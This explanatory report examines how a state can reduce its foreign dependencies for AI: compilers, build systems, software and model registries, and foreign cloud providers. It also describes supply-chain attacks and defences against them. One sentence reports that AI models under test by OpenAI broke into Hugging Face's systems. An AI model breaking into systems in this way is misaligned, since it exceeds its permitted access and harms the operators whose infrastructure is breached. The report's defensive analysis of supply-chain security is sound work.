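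Both services eventually worked, and one matched or exceeded the reference scores on two standard tests. Yu did not run a controlled speed comparison with Nvidia, so the study is better evidence of how hard it is to move a service than of how fast the service runs afterwards. The study also used unusually complex models, and a simpler service might be easier to move.

Keeping up with new models may take more work than the initial switch. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and Su, 2026), a benchmark from Huawei, says that engineers writing kernels by hand can't keep pace with new model designs and number formats. AI tools can do some of this work, but results so far are uneven. In *AscendGYM* (2026), the best speed-up was 3.29 times on one Ascend kernel and 1.17 times on another.

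Choosing CANN also means depending on a Chinese supplier. In 2025 Huawei promised to publish most of CANN's source code, but for the compiler it promised only the interfaces. The US Commerce Department warned the same year that using Huawei's Ascend chips, which CANN runs on, could breach US export rules.

Fully open GPUs exist only in research. *Inside VOLT* (2025) describes an open compiler for Vortex, an open GPU design. A state could study and change both, but Vortex cannot replace Nvidia's H200.

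### Three attacks on build systems

Even if a compiler is sound, an attacker can interfere while it runs. Software companies use build systems, machines that fetch the source code, compile it, test the result and prepare it for signing. An attacker who controls one can insert malicious code into a genuine, signed release.

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Attackers entered its systems in 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In February 2020 they placed a program on the build system. When Orion was being compiled, this program swapped one source file for a copy with a back door, then put the original back, so developers who read the source saw nothing wrong.

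SolarWinds signed the altered versions and released them from March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers went further into only a small share of those networks. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. The security company FireEye, also a victim, found the back door in December 2020 after its staff questioned why an employee's account had a second phone registered for logging in.

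A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning trust through useful work on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in almost every Linux distribution, and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, this person released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a back door. Test files in the public repository held the hidden code, but the script that activated it during a build appeared only in the release archives.

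On some systems, the back door would have let anyone with a particular secret key take over a machine through its remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March because logins took about half a second longer than usual. The affected versions had reached test releases of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable releases that most servers use.

Attackers can also target the ready-made steps that projects add to their builds. In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub build step that more than 23,000 projects used. They moved its version labels to malicious code, so even projects that requested an old version received that code. The code copied passwords and keys from the build machine into the build logs, which anyone could read if the project was public.

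StepSecurity, a company that monitors builds, noticed an unexpected network connection and reported it. Another company, Endor Labs, counted 218 projects that had exposed secrets. Projects that identified the build step by the hash of its exact code were generally safe, because a hash always refers to the same code. Any state project that builds on GitHub, as OpenGateLLM does, can do the same.

### Reproducible builds, small seeds and provenance

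Alert people found all three attacks through small oddities, which is a poor basis for national security. Three newer practices offer more systematic checks.

Reproducible builds let different people compile the same source and get identical files. Ordinary builds often produce different files for mundane reasons, such as recording the time or the name of a temporary folder. Once developers remove these differences, a state can rebuild a program on its own machines and compare the result's hash with that of the official release.

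An independent rebuild from clean source would have exposed the altered Orion files. But Orion's source was private, so only SolarWinds or someone it trusted could have rebuilt it. The company later began building releases in separate environments and comparing the results. Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release archives would not have helped, because every rebuild would have contained the same back door. Comparing the archives with the public repository would have revealed the extra script.

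Debian's packages are now well over 90% reproducible, and Fedora set itself a target of 99% in 2025. Outsiders cannot check most commercial software by rebuilding it. GPU programs can be reproducible too, and Nvidia's CUDA compiler, nvcc, has a setting that keeps temporary file names, which can vary between builds, out of the output. But everyone who rebuilds a CUDA program uses the same closed assembler, ptxas, so matching results cannot prove that ptxas has not been tampered with.

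Bootstrapping addresses Thompson's problem by building a compiler up from a tiny seed program instead of starting with an existing compiler. Since 2023 the Linux distribution GNU Guix has been able to start from a program of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and so on through a simple C compiler to modern GCC. The process still needs a processor, a running Linux kernel and a program to manage the steps. Most other distributions still begin with compilers that somebody else built.

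Provenance records cover the build itself. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an open standard that began at Google. Its provenance record states which source went into a file and which system built it. The standard has three levels for builds:

- Level 1 requires the record to exist.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it.
- Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of reach of the build steps.

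A rule that every release must come directly from the public repository, with a record to prove it, would have blocked the XZ archives. Jia Tan would have had to put the script in the repository, where others might have seen it. SLSA would have helped less at SolarWinds, because a compromised build system can sign a false record. SLSA Level 3 makes such a compromise harder, but users must still trust whoever runs the build service.

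Signed records of where software came from are becoming more common, but in 2025 only about one in six uploads to PyPI, the main download site for Python software, carried one. Many open-source projects create these records on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so a foreign state that relies on the records is trusting Microsoft's account of the software's origin. The state can avoid this by rebuilding important packages at home and signing its own records.

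### Compilers and build systems under the four tests

A copy of GCC, LLVM or nvcc keeps working without contact with its supplier, and a state can store the installation files. Problems would arise later, when new GPUs need a newer ptxas or somebody finds a serious bug in the old one. A build service hosted by a foreign company can stop immediately, so a state needs its own build machines and copies of everything they download.

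A state can read the source of open compilers such as GCC or LLVM and use diverse double-compiling to confirm that the compiler it runs matches that source. Because ptxas and cuBLAS are closed, it can study only their machine code, and the licence restricts some of that study.

Engineers can repair an open compiler themselves, but they have to wait for Nvidia to fix a fault in ptxas. They may be able to avoid the fault by rewriting the kernel or, with more effort, by moving it to another manufacturer's chip. Kernels written in Triton are easier to move, and a state can begin converting its kernels to Triton while it still has access to CUDA.

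A state can shut out the supplier more easily at this layer than at most others, because a compiler does not need a connection to its maker. A state that builds offline with versions it has tested can prevent the supplier from changing them further, but it cannot remove a back door that was already in a closed tool when it arrived.

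## What does a state lose when software and model registries are run abroad?

A state that compiles all its own software can still depend on foreign organisations for the code it compiles. Programmers download most of an AI application by name from registries, and American organisations run five of the most important registries.

| Registry | What people download | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Python packages | The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit |
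| npm | JavaScript packages | GitHub |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Docker, a Californian company |
| GitHub | Source code and build steps | Microsoft |
| Hugging Face | Models and datasets | Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders |

US law applies to all five. Its export rules largely exempt software that anyone can already download, which covers most of what these registries hold. But US sanctions can forbid a company to serve certain people or places, so a registry may have to block them from downloading even exempt files.

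### What happens during an installation

OpenGateLLM, the French gateway, needs version 1.43.0 of the "openai" package. When an engineer installs it, the work goes roughly like this:

1. pip, Python's standard installer, asks PyPI for "openai". PyPI returns a list of files for every version, with a hash for each.
2. pip picks version 1.43.0 and reads which other packages it needs. There are eight, and most can be any version within a range. For httpx, which handles web requests, the range runs from 0.23.0 up to, but not including, 1.0.
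3. pip looks up each of the eight, normally takes the newest version in the range, and reads what that version needs in turn. httpx needs httpcore, which needs h11.
4. Once it has a set of versions that fit together, pip downloads the files, checks them against PyPI's hashes and installs them.

The engineer asked for one package, but the command downloaded about fifteen. vLLM, which runs the models, brings in more than a hundred. The command specified a version only for "openai", so running it again a month later may fetch a new version of httpx that nobody at the ministry has examined. The hash check doesn't prevent this, because PyPI supplies both the packages and the hashes.

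Containers and models work in a similar way. Docker Hub looks up a label such as "latest" and sends whichever image the label currently points to. Hugging Face sends the current files of a model unless the user asks for a particular revision.

### Three powers of a registry

Whoever runs a registry can refuse a user, decide which file a name refers to, and remove or replace a file.

npm's operators used the second and third of these powers in a single dispute in 2016. A messaging company called Kik wanted the package name "kik", and npm took it from the programmer who had registered it. In protest he deleted more than 250 of his other packages. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, often without their developers knowing, and builds failed around the world until npm put the deleted version back a few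 hours later.

Political cases are harder to judge. 404 Media found in *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* (late 2023) that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but kept similar ones of the American president. In 2022 GitHub suspended some Russian accounts, and the users' comments and proposed changes disappeared from other people's projects. GitHub later restored the material, but *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) notes that it had not warned the projects' maintainers.

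### GitHub's sanctions restrictions

In July 2019 GitHub restricted users in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other places under US sanctions. They could still use public repositories but lost access to private repositories and paid services. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company had tried to do no more than the law required, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019).

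The restrictions on Iran lasted about eighteen months. In January 2021 GitHub announced that the US Treasury had licensed it to offer all its services there. GitHub now also serves developers in Cuba. It limits those in Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk mostly to public repositories, and offers no services in North Korea.

GitHub currently bars users from working on its platform on behalf of a sanctioned country's government, so an Iranian ministry cannot benefit from a licence that helps Iranian students. It also stops some owners of locked private repositories from downloading or deleting their contents, because it believes US law forbids this. Someone with a free individual account can get the code back only by making it public, which is irreversible.

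*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) found that, of 5,743 Iranian developers who had registered before the restrictions, 34% stopped contributing while the restrictions were in force. Almost 96% of those came back afterwards. The true rate of return was probably lower, because the study excluded everyone who made no contributions in 2022, which would have removed most people who left for good. The 34% may be too low for the same reason.

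### Docker Hub's block on Russia

On 30 May 2024 Docker Hub stopped working for users in Russia, without notice. *Docker.hub is not accessible from Russia*, a thread on Docker's forum, includes the error message they saw. The message cited US export rules and listed Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan, Syria and Crimea as blocked, but not Russia.

The Record's *Developer platform Docker Hub suspends services in Russia* reports that Docker did not reply when asked why it had suspended the service. A Russian lawyer suspected a link to a proposed US rule on cloud services, but The Record could not confirm this. Docker had stopped selling subscriptions to Russian and Belarusian companies in 2022 but left free downloads open. The block may therefore have been a new policy, a cautious reading of the law or a mistake in a list of addresses.

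Russian hosting companies responded by setting up mirrors, servers that pass on copies of another site's files. Timeweb Cloud and Reg.ru each offered one that users could adopt by adding a line to Docker's settings. Docker later restored access, apparently within days, but Reg.ru warns that Docker could block Russia again. Reg.ru's mirror is a proxy that relays requests to Docker Hub, which gets around a block on Russian addresses. If Docker also blocked the proxy, the mirror could not supply new images.

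The next year, on 20 October 2025, an accidental failure in Amazon's cloud region in Virginia took Docker Hub down completely for users everywhere for more than an hour and a half. Docker did not fully restore the service until the following morning. A mirror that already held the necessary images would have kept a ministry's builds going through both events.

### China's block on Hugging Face

In the third case, the users' own government blocked access. Chinese users had trouble reaching Hugging Face in May 2023 and had lost access by 12 September. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China* that the company confirmed the problem in October and said it could do little about government regulations.

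China's reason for blocking Hugging Face is not publicly known. L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, suspects in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that the cause was the rules on generative AI that took effect that August, since Hugging Face offered models that did not comply. L-Squared adds that the government may also have wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms. The block appears to have lasted. In *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reports that the main site is still blocked and that users have recently lost the separate address for trying out models as well.

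Universities and companies could often use a virtual private network legally, but individual programmers risked punishment for using one. One Beijing engineer wrote to officials that training models had become almost impossible.

The main Chinese substitute was ModelScope, which Alibaba launched in November 2022. It had just over 1,000 models in July 2023, when Hugging Face had hundreds of thousands. Chinese technology companies were also reluctant to put their models on a competitor's site, according to L-Squared. But by June 2024, Alibaba claimed more than 5 million users and was opening ModelScope to English speakers, CDO Magazine (2024) reported. Chinese AI was growing quickly anyway, so these figures don't show how much the block contributed to ModelScope's growth.

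Other software adapted too. Xinference's *Download Sources* explains that Xinference, a program for running models, switches to ModelScope automatically on computers set to Simplified Chinese. Xinference can also use a mirror of Hugging Face. Open licences allow such copies. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, continued to publish their models on Hugging Face for users abroad.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, and promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and every make of chip. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.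 The deal had not closed by 4 December, and Nvidia was aiming to close it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

The purchase would put the largest model registry under the same company as the GPU firmware and the CUDA compiler, so a foreign state's dispute with Nvidia could affect all three. Huang's promise covers only commercial favouritism. The same government could give Hugging Face orders after the purchase as before it.

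### Worms in the registries

Users notice a refusal immediately. They may not notice a poisoned package, because it arrives from the usual registry under the usual name.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm. It stole developers' publishing credentials, then published infected versions of their other packages. The US agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. A second wave in November affected roughly 800. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists further campaigns in April and May 2026.

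On 12 May 2026 a criminal group released the code of one of these successors, which became the basis for a new worm, Miasma. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* counts at least 89 compromised packages between 1 and 5 June. The first 32 belonged to Red Hat. Attackers had got in with a stolen login cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in. The cookie had been on criminal markets for seven weeks.

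The next wave began late on 3 June and hit an AI company hardest. Likhith (2026), in *Miasma npm Supply Chain Attack*, reports 57 compromised packages and more than 286 malicious versions in under two hours. The most widely used was the official package for Vapi.ai, a service for building AI voice assistants. It had more than 408,000 downloads a month, or about 570 an hour. Some of those would have been older, pinned versions, so there were probably fewer than 570 infected downloads an hour.

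Warnings cannot keep up with attacks on package registries. On 24 June attackers used one maintainer's credentials to infect 20 packages in three seconds, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Infects Multiple LeoPlatform npm Packages* (2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published its alert, *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), five days later. Such an alert helps organisations find and clean infected machines, but only precautions already in place could have kept the packages out.

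The registries have made some improvements. For example, version 12 of npm's installer blocks installation scripts unless the user allows them. But Korolevski (2026), in *Miasma Worm Returns to npm*, found that in July 2026 a new variant of the worm that did not need such scripts appeared in four packages Shai-Hulud had already hijacked. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed that same month that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's own systems.

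### A national mirror with pinned hashes

Suppose a ministry's assistant needs 150 packages, one container image and gpt-oss-120b, which takes up about 65 gigabytes. The state could protect itself with a mirror:

1. On a connected machine, engineers let the installer choose versions once. They save the result in a lock file, which lists the exact version and SHA-256 hash of every file.
2. They copy those files to servers inside the country.
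3. They set the ministry's machines to download only from the mirror and to reject any file whose hash is not on the list.

The machines must use the mirror alone because different registries can hold different packages under the same name. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, kept a package called torchtriton on its own site. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name, and for five days people installing test versions of PyTorch received it instead.

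If every foreign registry cut the country off, the ministry could still set up a new server with exactly the same software as before, using local copies that nobody abroad can change. It would have only what its engineers had already copied. All of PyPI would fit in tens of terabytes, which a government can easily afford, but Hugging Face holds many petabytes, so the engineers would have to choose their models in advance.

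A mirror also preserves malicious files. If the engineers had made their lock file during the Miasma wave of 3 June, it could have listed the hash of an infected package. Every machine would then have accepted that package as correct, and the mirror would have kept supplying it even after npm removed the original.

A waiting period reduces this risk. If the mirror accepted only versions at least a week old, it would avoid most attacks discovered within days. A week's wait would not have stopped the XZ Utils back door, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Engineers also need a way to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

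After a cut-off, the main problem is getting fixes. If each of the 150 packages needed one urgent fix every three years, the ministry would need 50 a year, or about one a week. Normally its engineers would download each fix and test it. Without outside help, they would have to find each flaw, understand code they didn't write, repair it and check that the other 149 packages still worked.

Complete isolation is unlikely for open-source software. Someone abroad could repost a public fix, and Software Heritage, a non-profit based in France, archives source code from GitHub, PyPI and many other sites. The ministry would still need people who could judge whether a fix from an unfamiliar source was genuine and adapt it to the version in use.

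### Model files that can run code

Many older model files can run code, though a model file ought to contain little more than numbers. These older files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so loading a malicious file may be enough to compromise it. In 2024 the security company JFrog found about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face.

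Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which holds the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them. An outside audit in 2023 found no serious flaw that would let such a file run code. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch by default loads only plain data from pickle files. Earlier versions offered the same protection as an option, but a flaw let a malicious file get around it.

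A state can require safetensors for every model on its mirror and convert older files on an isolated machine. But some models on Hugging Face also need Python code from the same download, which engineers have to review like any other software. Using a safe format doesn't help engineers detect harmful behaviour the model has learned, either.

Signatures deal with a different risk, that someone has swapped the file. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in the model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then detect a changed, missing or added file, even if the registry made the change.

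A developer can sign a model with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. A ministry could also test a model, sign it with its own key and let its servers load only models with that signature. The servers would then reject a model that had been swapped after the test, wherever the file came from.

### Paying the people who maintain packages

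Volunteers maintain many of the packages that governments use. The XZ attacker became a maintainer partly because the project's original developer was overworked and had little help. A state that pays maintainers reduces this weakness for itself and for everyone else who uses the packages.

Germany has done the most in this area. Its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, put more than €23 million into about 60 open-source projects between 2022 and late 2024. Almost €600,000 of that went to Log4j, a small logging library in which a flaw had endangered systems around the world in December 2021. The agency also pays some maintainers directly.

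Funding a fix in a package that German ministries use protects those ministries, even though other countries, including rivals, get the same benefit for free. Unlike a mirror, funding also creates a group of people who know the code and could keep a national copy going in an emergency, especially if some of them live in the country.

Public money can come with political conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation gave up a $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation, which would have paid for tools to check new uploads to PyPI for malware. The terms would have restricted diversity programmes throughout the foundation, whose annual budget was about $5 million. Anthropic pledged $1.5 million in January 2026. A foreign government could have paid the same sum for work that protects its own downloads from PyPI.

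### Registries under the four tests

If a registry denies a state access, applications already installed keep running, and a mirror lets the state rebuild them or set up new servers. The main remaining problem is getting security fixes.

Most packages are open source, so a state can read them, but few ministries could examine 150 packages and every update to them. Ministries would do better to concentrate on the packages that handle passwords or personal data. Engineers would also have to rebuild any compiled code from source.

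A state can make modifications more easily at this layer than at the layers below. Open licences generally let it repair a package and publish the result on its own mirror, where it decides which file each name refers to. But its version will diverge from the original, and each later update will take more work to merge.

Pinned hashes keep a registry from changing what a ministry installs, but the registry's operator can still see which packages and versions the ministry requests. Those requests show what software the ministry runs and which known flaws that software may have. If all government machines download through one mirror, the operator sees only the mirror's requests and cannot easily tell which ministry uses which package.

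## What can a foreign cloud provider still do in a data centre on national soil?

A ministry that keeps its own copies of software packages still needs machines to run them on. Many governments rent these from three American companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. Together they hold about 70% of the EU's cloud market, and European providers hold 13%, according to a European Parliament study cited in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* ("The EU is looking for digital sovereignty") (Ströbele Romero, 2026). All three have built data centres in Europe, partly to reassure government customers. Local law applies in those buildings, but the provider still runs the software that controls the servers.

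### The services behind a rented machine

Engineers divide a cloud into two parts. The data plane does the customer's work, such as running a model or storing files. The control plane creates, configures, authorises and stops that work. It includes three services that an AI system can hardly start without:

- The identity service checks which person or program is making a request and what they may do. After a successful login it issues a token, a signed digital pass that the other services accept for a limited time, often an hour.
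- Orchestration software decides which machine runs which program, and restarts programs that fail.
- The key management service holds the keys that protect stored data and decides who may use them.

The usual orchestration software is Kubernetes, an open-source system that began at Google. An engineer gives Kubernetes a description of what should be running, such as three copies of a model. Its API server, the program that receives all requests, stores the description in a database. A scheduler then picks machines with enough memory and free GPUs, and a small program on each machine, the kubelet, starts the containers. Other programs keep comparing what is running with the description and correct any difference. Anyone with sufficient access to the API server can therefore shut down a service by changing the number of copies in its description to zero.

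Customers can run Kubernetes themselves on rented machines. Many prefer a managed version, in which the cloud provider runs the API server and its database.

### Starting one copy of a model

Suppose a ministry runs its letter-summarising assistant in an American company's data centre in its own capital, using managed Kubernetes. Demand rises, and the ministry wants one more copy of the model:

1. The ministry's deployment program logs in to the identity service and receives a token.
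2. It asks the control plane for a machine with a GPU. The control plane checks the token, the ministry's permissions and the state of its account, then creates a virtual machine on a suitable server.
3. The new machine joins the ministry's Kubernetes cluster. The scheduler assigns it a copy of the model, and the kubelet downloads the container from a registry.
4. The model's weights are on an encrypted disk, along with an encrypted copy of the key that unlocks them. The machine asks the key management service to decrypt that key, and the service checks whether the machine has permission.
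5. The machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU. Once it passes a health check, a load balancer, which shares out incoming requests, starts sending it letters.

The provider could refuse at any of these steps, except perhaps supplying the container, which might come from the ministry's own registry. Once the model is running, it needs the control plane much less. The kubelet keeps containers running even when it cannot reach the API server, so the assistant might work for days without the control plane. But nobody could add capacity or replace a broken machine during that time, and the provider could still stop the assistant by turning the machine off.

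Attackers also value cloud providers' signing keys. In 2023 Chinese hackers obtained one of Microsoft's and used it to forge login tokens, which let them read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how they had got the key.

### How a fault in Virginia reached other countries

The AWS failure that took down Docker Hub in October 2025 began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. According to InfoQ (2025), the cause was a hidden defect in the system that manages DynamoDB's entries in the DNS, the internet's address book. Two automated programs updated the entries at the same time and left an empty record, so other services could no longer find the database.

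AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) puts the disruption at about fourteen and a half hours, although DynamoDB itself recovered in under three. The system that launches new machines depended on DynamoDB and had fallen badly behind, so launches kept failing for most of the next eight hours. Machines already running stayed healthy. Converge Digest counted more than 75 affected services, including SageMaker, which customers use to train and run AI models.

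The fault was in one region, northern Virginia, but AWS ran parts of some worldwide services there. Its identity service checks existing permissions locally in each region, but changes to users and permissions went through Virginia. An administrator in Frankfurt could therefore have had trouble adding a user during the outage. Amazon also found that a defect in Redshift, its service for analysing large datasets, made it look up users' groups in Virginia. As a result, some customers in every region could not run queries with their usual credentials for about an hour and a half.

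heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Britain's tax authority and Lloyds Bank also had problems, although AWS has a region in London. Some of these organisations may have chosen to put part of their systems in Virginia, so Amazon's design may not explain every foreign failure. A ministry can look for dependencies on other regions in advance by blocking a test system's traffic to those regions and then trying to restart the system.

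### What the US CLOUD Act requires

In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that a US warrant did not apply to data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the question by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act.

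Under the Act, a provider of communications or cloud services must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The duty falls on the company, and a company that can retrieve a file from Dublin controls that file. The Act binds any such provider under the jurisdiction of US courts, which includes American companies and can include foreign ones that do enough business in the United States. A parent company may also have to hand over data held by its European subsidiary if the parent controls that data.

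Under the CLOUD Act, US officials still need the same legal process for data on foreign servers as for data at home. For the content of messages and files, that generally means a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt their customers' data. Intelligence agencies have used a separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which doesn't require a warrant for each foreign target.

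A provider can contest a demand by arguing that the warrant is too broad or otherwise defective. If disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, the provider also has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow the demand, provided the customer is not American and does not live in the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The EU opened talks on one in 2019 but had not concluded them by 2025. Without an agreement, the provider can still ask the court to weigh the foreign country's interests under the older doctrine of comity, but the court has more freedom to refuse.

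Under EU data protection law, a foreign court's order is not sufficient grounds for handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it, though other legal grounds may apply. A provider could therefore break European law by obeying an American warrant. The customer might never find out, because a US judge can forbid the provider to disclose the request.

Other countries make similar demands. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld a Canadian police order for data that OVHcloud held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, contested the ruling and argued that French law barred it from complying directly.

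### Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Public bodies had entrusted data on French citizens to Microsoft through UGAP, the state's central purchasing agency. The inquiry's rapporteur, Dany Wattebled, asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass this data on under a US government order without the explicit agreement of the French authorities.

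"No, I cannot guarantee it," Carniaux answered in French, "but, again, it has never happened before." He also told the senators that Microsoft resists requests without a proper legal basis but must comply with valid ones.

Many commentators quoted only the first half of his answer. That half confirms that Microsoft is legally exposed to such orders, which was already clear from the CLOUD Act, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft has ever handed over French public data. The secrecy orders make the second half hard for outsiders to verify.

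### Three cases of withdrawn service

The CLOUD Act covers data disclosure and does not let US officials order a provider to cut off a customer. They would use sanctions or export controls for that. Providers can also withdraw service for their own reasons.

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". By both accounts, Khan lost access but the court as a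 whole did not. It remains unclear from these accounts who disconnected him, and whether Microsoft had told the court that it had no choice.

The second case involved European sanctions. Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of EU law and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services at the end of July, before the court had ruled. It did not publish its legal reasoning, so it is unclear whether EU law required the suspension. The lawsuit may have sped up the restoration, but Microsoft said it was also talking to the EU.

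In the third case, no government is known to have asked for the restriction. *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft data centres in Europe. Microsoft investigated, and on 25 September it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's files. It did not confirm everything the journalists' sources had said about the recordings and their military use. *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had already moved its data elsewhere, and an Israeli official said the decision did no operational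 damage.

These cases show that a provider can cut off one official, company or military unit within days, and that customers may have to argue about the reasons afterwards. Unit 8200 fared best because it had apparently moved its data before it lost access. Microsoft did not shut down a whole government's cloud in any of these cases, so they are weak evidence about how likely such a shutdown is.

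### Five remedies and what each leaves open

A ministry can keep its main encryption key in a secure device in its own building, so the cloud must contact that device whenever it needs to unlock a stored file. If a US court demanded the ministry's archive, the provider could hand over only encrypted data, unless the device had released the keys.

An AI service normally has to decrypt data before using it. To summarise a letter, the model turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by its weights, and ordinary encryption would make the result wrong. The letter, the weights and the key that decrypted them are therefore all readable in memory while the service runs. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for everyday use with large language models. Confidential computing protects the memory from the cloud operator, but the ministry must then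 trust the chip makers. The provider can still stop the service under either approach, even if the ministry holds the keys. A ministry that loses its keys also loses access to its encrypted archive.

Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU. Its identity and billing systems are separate from those of other AWS regions, so a repeat of the Virginia fault should do it much less harm. Amazon says these staff would also have a copy of the source code needed to maintain the services if contact with the United States broke down. But Amazon still owns the subsidiaries. Their managers might refuse an American order that broke European law, and no court is publicly known to have tested whether the parent company could then overrule them.

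Some French companies are set up to run licensed copies of American cloud software in their own data centres. S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, runs Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to run Microsoft's. In December 2025, S3NS obtained SecNumCloud, the French security certification, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. This arrangement gives stronger protection against the CLOUD Act because the American company neither owns the operator nor holds the data. But the American company still writes the software, so the French operator would have to inspect each update well enough to notice anything harmful. An export order could also stop the updates, and the operator would then have to maintain an enormous system that it did not write.

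**Disconnected installations.** Google and Microsoft also sell versions of their clouds that run in a customer's building with no network connection to the company. The supplier therefore can't read data or send a shutdown command remotely. The customer gets fewer services, must buy enough GPUs for its busiest day, and still relies on the supplier for updates. Some licences also need periodic renewal, so the installation would keep running for only a limited time if the supplier cut the customer off.

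A government can choose a locally owned cloud provider that writes or adapts its own control plane, often from open-source parts. This removes the foreign cloud company, but the GPUs still run Nvidia's signed firmware. Foreign subsidiaries can also expose a domestic company to foreign orders, as the Ontario case shows.

Domestic ownership does not prevent accidents. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took 647 public systems offline and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup elsewhere. A second site would have limited the damage more than a change of owner.

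### How the EU scores a cloud's sovereignty

The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed a way to compare such offers when it bought cloud services for EU institutions. European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) set out eight objectives, each with a weight:

| Objective | What the assessors look at | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Who owns, finances and makes decisions for the provider | 15% |
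| Legal and jurisdictional | Whether foreign laws can reach the service | 10% |
| Data and AI | Who controls the keys, data and models | 10% |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run and support the service alone | 15% |
| Supply chain | Where hardware, firmware and software come from | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards, open source and access to designs | 15% |
| Security and compliance | Who monitors the service and can fix it | 10% |
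| Environmental | Energy use, raw materials and recycling | 5% |

Assessors divide a provider's points for each objective by the maximum, multiply the result by that objective's weight, and add up the eight figures. A provider that earned half the points for supply chain and full marks for everything else would score 90%.

The framework also gives each objective a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

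- SEAL-0: non-EU parties have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but non-EU parties have indirect control.
- SEAL-3: non-EU parties have only marginal control.
- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

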